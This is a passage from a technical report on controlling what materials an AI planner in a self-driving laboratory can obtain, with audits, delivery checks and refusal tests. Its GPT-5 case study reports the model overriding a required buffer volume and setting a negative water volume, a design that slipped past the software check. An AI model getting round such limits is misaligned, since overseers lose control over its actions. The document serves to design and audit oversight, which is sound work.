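Buying them all can be expensive. The company onepot, which uses automation to make molecules to order, estimates that a diverse stock of starting materials would cost tens of millions of dollars, with no guarantee that customers' orders would use much of it. According to *onepot CORE* (2026), the company instead relies on suppliers whose performance it has checked and who hold large stocks in the United States. It also excludes some types of material, including highly reactive molecules, from the combined catalogue. A laboratory could likewise approve a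 list of materials without stocking most of them.

Approving a list in advance loosens the inventory bound, because the reachable set grows as soon as people approve the list, even if the laboratory has not bought anything on it. onepot found that the number of possible combinations grows with the square of the number of starting materials. In the ester example, doubling the list from 10 acids and 10 alcohols to 20 of each raises the number of esters from 100 to 400. Batching avoids this when the planner predicts its needs well, because people then add only what it is about to use.

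### GPT-5 and the missing reagents

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) gives a detailed example of a planner limited by what it had in stock. The researchers are all current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo Bioworks, which paid for the study.

GPT-5 had to find the recipe with the lowest cost per gram of protein for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The mixture contains lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many smaller ingredients such as salts, amino acids and energy sources. The test protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure.

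GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each with four copies of 78 different mixtures, plus controls. Before a plate could run, software checked that every reagent was available in the inventory and that its volume was within the permitted range. Some designs failed these checks, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures and prepared and loaded the reagents.

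The work took six months and had six steps.

| Step | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 designed mixtures with no earlier results to work from |
| 1 | 32 | It had the results of Step 0, and suggested reagents that the laboratory lacked |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began to add the suggested reagents |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools, a key paper and more detailed data; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
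| 4 | 62 | Much the same approach as in Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | A scoring guide written by experts helped to select the designs |

These add up to 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580, which Smith and colleagues also use for the whole project.

#### How the new reagents arrived

GPT-5 could not order anything, but in many of its laboratory notes it suggested reagents that were not on its list. It made so many suggestions that the researchers asked it to rank them. Staff then bought the ones that were commercially available and made them available for Step 2 or Step 3.

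GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents. Several of these, including glucose, potassium phosphate, adenosine, guanine and catalase, appear in one or more of the best mixtures. It also suggested enzymes that might help regenerate the mixture's energy supply, but it could not test most of them because staff were unable to buy them, a problem unrelated to approval.

One especially good suggestion from GPT-5 was to replace nucleoside triphosphates, the usual form of the RNA building blocks the mixture needs, with cheaper monophosphates. Michael Jewett's group at Stanford had independently found that this saved a great deal of money, but GPT-5 suggested it before it had access to their paper. A laboratory that ignored its planner's requests would have missed this saving.

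The ranking was an incomplete guide to what GPT-5 would need, because it left out nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3 that GPT-5 later used in all of the best mixtures. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in Step 2 and more in Step 3.

The best recipe produced the protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the recipe from Jewett's group. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

#### The plate that broke a volume rule

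Every well was supposed to contain 2 microlitres of a base buffer and have a total volume of 20 microlitres. In one plate, GPT-5 tried to override the buffer volume to make room for more of the other reagents. The design passed the software check, and the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. The researchers then tightened the check to prevent this from happening again.

Scientific American describes what is probably the same incident. After GPT-5 gained access to new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as possible and set the volume of water to a negative number. According to the article, technicians noticed the problem and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

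Only one other plate had a fundamental flaw, a unit conversion error that left its wells with only glucose and ribose. Two flawed plates out of 480 is a good record, but the buffer plate is a warning for anyone who relies on software to enforce a stock list. New materials gave the planner a reason to violate a rule that had caused no such trouble before, and the check had a gap. A laboratory should retest its checks whenever it adds materials.

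#### What the study can and cannot show about cost

The study shows that a planner without purchasing power can still get useful new materials and produce a strong result. GPT-5 could not buy materials itself in any part of the experiment, so the study did not measure how much faster the work would have gone if it had been able to.

Smith and colleagues do not report how long it took to source the reagents, and the figure is also missing from OpenAI's account, Scientific American's article and the interview by Buntz (2026), *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*. The new reagents became available for Step 2 or Step 3, which suggests that the laboratory kept working while some of them were still on the way. If so, part of the delivery time did not reduce throughput.

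A formal sign-off would probably also have had little effect on throughput. If one person had reviewed the ranked list as a single batch, a two-day approval would have added at most two days, or about 1%, to six months of work. A ten-day approval would have reduced throughput by about 5%.

The study is weaker evidence about how well people vetted the reagents. The only test Smith and colleagues mention is whether a reagent was for sale. If that was the only test, GPT-5 in effect chose A, the set of approved additions, even though people placed every order. That may have been reasonable for ordinary ingredients in a protein mixture, but it would preserve little of an inventory bound.

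It is also unclear how much the new reagents contributed to the result. The largest improvement came in Step 3, when staff introduced new DNA and better lysate, but GPT-5 also gained internet access, better tools and Jewett's paper. Buntz (2026) notes in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Jewett considers the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own group's.

The cost of reagents other than DNA and lysate fell from $60 to $26 per gram, which accounts for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram. New reagents could also have lowered the cost indirectly by raising the yield, so that the same expensive lysate produced more protein. In Step 5, mixtures with adenosine had a median yield of 0.279 grams per litre, about twice that of mixtures without it. But GPT-5 decided which mixtures contained adenosine, and it may have added it mainly to recipes that were already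 good. To find out what the new reagents were worth, the researchers would have had to run Step 3 both with and without them.

### Results missed for lack of a material

A fixed stock causes no waiting, so the model counts no loss from it. The actual loss is the results that the planner cannot reach with that stock, and studies of synthesis planning give some idea of how large this loss can be.

In *Generate what you can make*, Hassen, Šícho and colleagues (2025) used software that works backwards from a desired molecule to materials in stock. With the 5,955 starting materials at Leiden University, the software found a complete route to around 60% of drug-like molecules. With the 17.4 million that are commercially available, about 3,000 times as many, it found one for around 70%. The difference was about 12 percentage points on most of the test sets.

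The routes from the smaller stock were two steps longer on average, but following them can still be quicker than buying. If each step takes a day, the planner spends two more days at the bench but avoids a two-day approval and a five-day delivery. The extra steps also lose material. If 80% survives each step, 64% is left after two. These routes were planned on paper, and some would fail in practice, but Hassen and colleagues made three new molecules entirely from the university's stock, and one was clearly active against its target enzyme.

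Limiting a planner to a stock of about 6,000 materials reduces throughput only slightly, because the planner can still reach most of the molecules it could reach from the whole market. The inventory bound therefore excludes very little. A laboratory that wants it to exclude a lot needs a much smaller or more specialised stock, and should expect to miss more results.

*LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports an even smaller loss. Its software designs molecules by choosing reactions and ingredients. Restricting it to ingredients in the catalogue of Enamine, a large chemical supplier, changed its top scores by only 1.4% to 3.8%. On three of the four tasks, the difference was no larger than the normal variation between runs. But a supplier's entire catalogue is a loose limit, and the software's language model mostly chose ingredients from it even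 without the restriction. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the software would perform in a laboratory with only a hundred bottles of ingredients.

### Fixed ingredients and exploratory synthesis

Approval slows some kinds of research much more than others. Some laboratories vary the amounts of the same few ingredients for months. The system in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) completes a cycle in about 17 minutes. Synthesis takes nine minutes, washing about three and a half, and choosing the next experiment about two. Measurements take most of the remaining time. As long as the ingredients stay the same, p is zero and a rule about new materials does not reduce throughput.

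If such a laboratory does need something new, it would lose about 170 cycles by sitting idle for two days while it waits. It should therefore settle its ingredients before a campaign starts, or have other work ready.

In exploratory synthesis, the planner makes unfamiliar molecules and often needs a new starting material for each one. Some of these are not in stock anywhere. Enamine offers to make any of 48 billion molecules on request from about 143,000 starting materials. Making and delivering one typically takes three to four weeks, and about 80% of attempts succeed, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Navigating Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2024). These figures presumably come from the supplier, so they may be optimistic.

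The table applies the model to several kinds of work. The values are illustrative, except for the 17-minute cycle and the made-to-order delivery time.

| Kind of work | T (days) | p | D (days) | Loss with two-day approval | Loss with ten-day approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cycles with fixed ingredients | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Recipes with an occasional new ingredient | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 2% | 9% |
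| The example above | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 6% | 25% |
| Exploratory synthesis from catalogue materials | 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 15% | 47% |
| Exploratory synthesis from made-to-order materials | 5 | 0.8 | 25 | 6% | 24% |
| Slow experiments | 30 | 0.2 | 5 | 1% | 6% |

Approval reduces throughput most when a planner often needs new materials that suppliers can deliver quickly. The percentage loss is smaller with made-to-order materials only because the laboratory already spends so much time waiting for deliveries. Such a laboratory could have a chemist review 50 proposed materials at once, since the supplier will take weeks to make them anyway.

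Approval delays also matter less when experiments are slow. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that in valuable research with few experiments, the physical work now takes up more of the schedule than the AI agent's decisions. When an experiment takes a month, a two-day review adds little delay, so the approver has time to be thorough.

### An experiment that would measure the cost

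A laboratory could measure the approval rule's effect on throughput directly by giving the same planner the same tasks with and without the rule. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar test for a program that checks whether actions are safe. Researchers would switch the program off to estimate its effect on throughput, but only in a simulation or in a test set-up that people had assessed for risk. The same caution applies to purchasing, and a laboratory can run the comparison without giving its planner the power to buy.

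People would first choose perhaps 100 harmless materials, review their combined effect on the reachable set, and put them in a locked store. The planner could request any of them from a catalogue. Staff would then release each material under one of four rules.

| Rule | When the planner gets the material |
|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it asks |
| Delivery only | After five days |
| Approval and delivery | After a real review, then five days |
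| Fixed stock | Never |

Comparing "immediate" with "delivery only" shows how much throughput is lost to delivery. Comparing "delivery only" with "approval and delivery" shows how much is lost to approval, including when the reviewer refuses reasonable requests. Comparing "immediate" with "fixed stock" shows the loss when the planner can use only what is already in stock. The five-day delay is artificial, so late couriers don't distort the results.

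Suitable tasks would include raising the yield of an ester or lowering the cost of a protein mixture. The laboratory should assign the rules to campaigns at random and keep the model, starting stock, machines and stopping point the same. Otherwise, several improvements could arrive at once, as in the GPT-5 study, and obscure the effect of the rules. The laboratory should record the number of rounds, the days needed to reach a set target, and the best result by a fixed date. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* recommends reporting throughput with the length of each batch, the number of machines working in parallel, and the cost of failed attempts, and advises against comparing figures from unequal workloads.

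A small effect takes many campaigns to detect. Suppose throughput varies between identical campaigns with a standard deviation of 10%. The laboratory would then need about 40 campaigns under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% loss at the usual significance level. Detecting a 25% loss would take only about four. A laboratory that finds no difference after a handful of campaigns can therefore rule out a very large loss from the approval process, but not a small one.

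Most laboratories will not run this experiment, but they can learn much from their own records. For every new material, the software should log when the planner requested it, when a person decided, when the order was placed, when the material was ready and when the planner first used it. The interval between the first two times is A, and the interval between the next two is most of D. The software should also log whether the machines were idle during the wait, because waiting does not reduce throughput if they were busy with equally useful work.

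Counting requests alone can understate how much throughput the laboratory loses. A planner that has learned that approval takes ten days may stop asking, which lowers p and makes the loss look small just as the rule begins to block more results. To detect this, the laboratory can have the planner note after every round which unlisted material it would have used if it could, as GPT-5 did in its laboratory notes. These notes should go to a person and have no connection to the purchasing system. If the same harmless reagent keeps appearing in them, the approver can consider it before the planner makes a formal request.

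## Checking deliveries and auditing changes to the stock list

The inventory bound depends on what enters the laboratory, so approving orders is not enough to preserve it. The supplier may send a different alcohol, a larger bottle or another grade. Someone may also link the right bottle to the wrong database entry, and the planner will then treat it as something else. A laboratory therefore has to check each delivery before the planner can use it, and regularly check that every change to the stock list was approved.

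### When the label is wrong

A receiver can usually spot a wrong bottle from its label, unless the label itself is wrong. In *Structural and Spectroscopic Analysis of the Kinase Inhibitor Bosutinib*, Levinson and Boxer (2012) describe buying the leukaemia drug bosutinib to study how it binds to a protein. While working out the crystal structure, they noticed that a chlorine atom seemed to be missing. They had received an isomer of bosutinib, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement. Mass spectrometry gave the expected mass for both the isomer and real bosutinib from another supplier. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which is sensitive to the arrangement of atoms, distinguished the two.

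McGown, Nafie and colleagues (2023), in *Chirality*, report several similar problems. One supplier sold them an equal mixture of two mirror-image molecules as a single form, with an analysis that appeared to show only one form. They also mention recently encountering a product labelled as an aldehyde that contained the alcohol used to make it. In the ester example, an unexpected alcohol could add ten esters.

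*Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* refers to multiple documented cases of purchased compounds that did not match their labels. None of these papers estimates how often this happens, and most of the products were specialised research compounds, which are harder to make and identify than ordinary solvents. Still, these cases are a good reason not to treat a supplier's certificate as proof of a compound's identity.

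### Matching order, delivery and invoice

The usual check in purchasing is a three-way match of purchase order, delivery record and invoice. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) lists comparing the types and quantities received with those ordered as an essential control on government payments. Software can enforce the match; the settings in Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* require approval for an invoice with discrepancies. Under Texas A&M University-Kingsville's *JavelinaBuy Receiving*, an invoice cannot be matched for payment until someone has recorded the delivery.

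This protects the laboratory's money but can come too late to protect the bound. If the invoice arrives three weeks after the bottle, the planner may already have used the contents. The laboratory should compare the order with the delivery before anyone can use the item, then check both against the invoice when it arrives. An unexpected product number on the invoice may still reveal a bottle that nobody recorded.

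The match also compares records, so it depends on someone having looked at the bottle. The Kingsville instructions for receiving a whole order make the packing-slip number optional, and a person could follow them without opening the box. According to Quartzy's *Receive requests and add to Inventory*, when a user clicks "Mark Received", the software creates a permanent note of what arrived, when, and who received it. Nobody can alter the note later, which helps an auditor, but it also means that a mistake stays in the note if the user didn't read the label.

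ControlHub's *Can I define quantity tolerances in my Receiving process?* warns that leaving the quantity tolerance blank removes the upper limit, so a user could receive 10,000 units against an order for 100. The system in SAP's *Configuring Over and Under Receiving* rejects entries above the tolerance, but the extra items are still in the delivery. If 12 bottles arrive against an order for ten, a receiver who cannot enter 12 might enter ten and shelve all 12. The laboratory's instructions should tell receivers to set aside the extra two and report them.

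### Receiving and release

US rules for drug manufacturers offer a stricter model than most research laboratories need. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a visual check of each container for correct labelling, damage, broken seals and contamination. The manufacturer then marks each lot as quarantined, approved or rejected. eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* prohibits using a lot until the quality control unit releases it. The manufacturer can rely on a supplier's report for purity and strength if it periodically verifies the supplier's results, but it must run at least one identity test itself.

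A self-driving laboratory could use a simpler procedure:

1. The receiver compares the label with the purchase order, including the product number, grade, concentration and amount, and checks the seal.
2. The receiver records the batch number, saves the certificate of analysis and compares it with the specification that people approved.
3. The item goes on a shelf that the robots cannot reach, and the database hides it from the planner.
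4. If the risk justifies it, someone measures what the material is.
5. A person, or a program that the planner cannot control, confirms that the material is on the stock list or has its own sign-off, and releases it.

Anything that fails the delivery check goes to a separate place for return or disposal. A researcher who wants to keep a wrong bottle because it looks useful needs sign-off, since keeping it adds a new material. The same applies to a substitute that the supplier sent without asking.

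#### When to measure identity

The label and certificate are usually enough for a sealed bottle of common solvent from a regular supplier. Measurement is more worthwhile for the first delivery of a new material and for anything without a manufacturer's seal, such as a borrowed bottle or a customer's sample.

The test should rule out the most likely mistakes. A refractometer, a cheap instrument that measures how much a liquid bends light, can distinguish butan-1-ol (refractive index about 1.399) from pentan-1-ol (about 1.410). Mass spectrometry can also separate those two, but it cannot distinguish butan-1-ol from its isomer butan-2-ol by mass alone, whereas NMR can.

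In a self-driving laboratory, the planner may control the instrument used to test deliveries. The planner can help interpret the spectrum, but a person or separate software should compare the original data with a reference before releasing the bottle.

Small academic groups often lack the time and equipment for such tests. McGown and colleagues advise them to demand full analyses from suppliers and keep a database of preferred suppliers. They argue that suppliers should bear the main responsibility for quality control.

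Holding items for testing delays experiments only modestly, if at all. In the earlier throughput example with a two-day approval, one more day for each new material lengthens the average round from 6.4 to 6.6 days, which lowers throughput by about 3%. For listed acetonitrile, a one-day hold raises the reorder point from 193 mL to about 237 mL but need not delay any experiments.

### Receiving options at Emerald Cloud Lab

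Besides setting a tolerance for the amount received, customers of Emerald Cloud Lab can choose how the database gets an item's mass, volume or count. The options for an order are as follows.

| Setting | Where the amount comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| UserSpecified | The customer | Nothing about the actual delivery |
| ProductDocumentation | Papers that arrive with the item | A difference between the papers and the order |
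| ExperimentallyMeasure | Weighing, measuring volume or counting on arrival | A container with too much or too little in it |
| None | No initial amount needed | Nothing |

When a customer has made-to-order materials sent directly from another company, the software's default is to weigh solids, measure the volume of liquids and count tablets. This is sensible for enforcing quantity limits, although measuring may require moving the sample to another container.

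Concentration has no "measure" option. According to Emerald Cloud Lab, the figure comes from the customer or the supplier's documents, or is left out of the database. A bottle of acid at twice the ordered concentration could therefore pass if its volume is correct.

Checking the amount delivered does not prove a chemical's identity either. A litre of butan-1-ol weighs about 810 g and a litre of pentan-1-ol about 814 g, so even a check with a 1% tolerance on both mass and volume would accept the wrong alcohol. The receiving record in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Maintenance, ReceiveInventory]* has fields for weight, volume, count and bottle caps that do not match their database entry, but none for a chemical identity test. Emerald's staff may well read the labels, and a customer could arrange an identity test as the first experiment on a new sample. The customer should keep the planner from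 using that sample for anything else until the result is in.

Emerald's records are more useful for tracing a mistake afterwards. An order can include batch numbers, scans of the supplier's papers, and the quantities received and still outstanding. If a supplier later admits that a batch was wrong, the customer can find the affected bottles and look for anything the planner made from them.

### Keeping the record and the bottle together

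Even after a correct delivery, a bottle's contents can become impossible to identify if the label falls off or someone pours them into another container. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI models control robots, includes a bottle with no readable label and no entry in the tracking system. In one example, the model declined to put the bottle in the reagent fridge because it could not identify the contents. Neither people nor robots should store unidentified bottles with the reagents, and a laboratory should enforce this rule in software rather than rely on the model's caution.

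Transfers between containers need similar care. The eCFR requires drug manufacturers to label each new container with the material's name or code, its receiving number, the amount and the batch it is for, and to have a second person confirm that the quality control unit released the material. A laboratory can do much of this by printing a new barcode whenever someone fills a robot's reservoir and programming the robot to reject any reservoir whose barcode is not linked to a released bottle.

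Cameras are a weaker substitute. The system in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* uses a webcam to compare a robot's deck with the planned layout. In one test, it gave the correct status for 389 of 406 observations of deck positions. But it recognises plates, racks and reservoirs, not the liquids in them, so a correctly placed reservoir would pass even if it wrongly held pentan-1-ol. It can warn the operator but cannot stop a run.

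### Auditing the stock list

The audit starts with a log of every change to the stock list. Each entry should include the old and new values, the time, the requester, the approver and the reason. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the rules for computer systems in medicine manufacturing, has similar requirements. It would prevent all users from editing the log and require reviewers who are not directly involved in the work it covers. GMP Publishing's *EMA* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target date for the revision. The rules would not apply to most research laboratories, but a laboratory could easily adopt these two requirements.

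#### Finding changes without an approval

A log may miss a change that someone makes directly in the database, as happened with the injection limit in Toronto. The laboratory should therefore also keep a copy of the last approved list where neither the planner nor everyday accounts can edit it. The current list should equal

(last approved list + approved additions) − approved removals.

Software can calculate the expected list and report every difference from the actual one. It has to compare entries, because a count can miss a substitution. A list of 120 materials with six approved additions and two approved removals should contain 124, and it would still contain 124 if butan-1-ol were replaced with pentan-1-ol without approval.

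The comparison should also cover product numbers, grades, maximum quantities and the products linked to reorder rules. A separate search should look for approvals from people who lacked the authority to give them at the time. The PIC/S draft calls for regular reviews of user accounts, partly to find access that someone forgot to remove.

These checks don't find a bottle that nobody recorded. To find one, an auditor has to pick bottles at random from the shelf and look for their records. If 5% of the bottles have no valid record, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

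#### Testing the refusals

Staff should repeat the earlier test, in which one of them logs in as the planner and tries to order vanillin, because a software update or a new connection can change what the account can do. The tester should also request a listed material, such as acetonitrile, and cancel the order afterwards. If the system refuses both requests, the login may have expired, so the test doesn't show whether the system is enforcing the stock list. Someone in purchasing should be ready to stop the vanillin order if it goes through, but the person who reads the alerts should not know about the test in advance.

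A similar test works for deliveries. A colleague can put a sealed bottle of vanillin in a box with a packing slip for a listed material, then see whether the receiver sets the bottle aside.

The laboratory should log real refusals as well as tests. Liu and colleagues' table is a good model. It lists how often each check stopped their agent, which program enforced the check and what it prevented. The table omits one refusal that occurred after they exported the log. To avoid such gaps, each audit should begin at the last entry the previous audit covered.

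### Warning signs

Most irregularities will have an ordinary explanation, but the laboratory should hold the material until someone has found it.

| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| A listed material has no approval | Someone made an urgent edit, software imported a catalogue, or the planner can edit the list |
| A maximum quantity rose just before a large order | Someone skipped the approval step for a busy project, or an account has too much access |
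| The label and the order have different product numbers | The supplier substituted a product or packed the wrong one |
| One person recorded many deliveries within a minute | The person did not open the boxes |
| A bottle has no record | It was a loan or an old bottle, or someone skipped a step on arrival |
| The log shows no refusals for months, including tests | The check or the logging has stopped working |

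### How often to run each check

The PIC/S draft sets no fixed interval and bases the frequency of reviews on risk. Delivery time is a useful guide to how often to check the stock list. If materials take five days to arrive, a daily comparison can find an unapproved entry before delivery, while a monthly one would often find it after the planner had used the material. A short program can do the comparison, so even a small laboratory can run it every night.

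The intervals below are reasonable starting points. A laboratory should shorten them after a failed test or an unexplained change.

| Check | Small academic laboratory | Large cloud laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Compare label, order and approval | Every delivery | Every delivery, with barcode scans |
| Measure identity | New materials and unsealed containers | The same, plus a random sample of routine deliveries |
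| Compare the stock list with the approved copy | Every night | After every change, and every night |
| Read the log of changes and refusals | Monthly | Weekly |
| Request an unlisted item from the planner's account | Every three months, and after software changes | Weekly, and after software changes |
| Plant a wrong delivery | Once a year | Monthly at each site |
| Look up records for bottles on the shelf | 20 bottles every three months | 60 bottles a month at each site |
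| Review who can approve and edit | Every three months, and when someone leaves | Monthly, and when someone leaves |

A cloud laboratory has to run the stock-list checks separately for each customer, because a material that one customer has approved may be new to another. In a small laboratory, the main difficulty is finding an independent reviewer. Two neighbouring groups could review each other's logs, which might take an hour a month.
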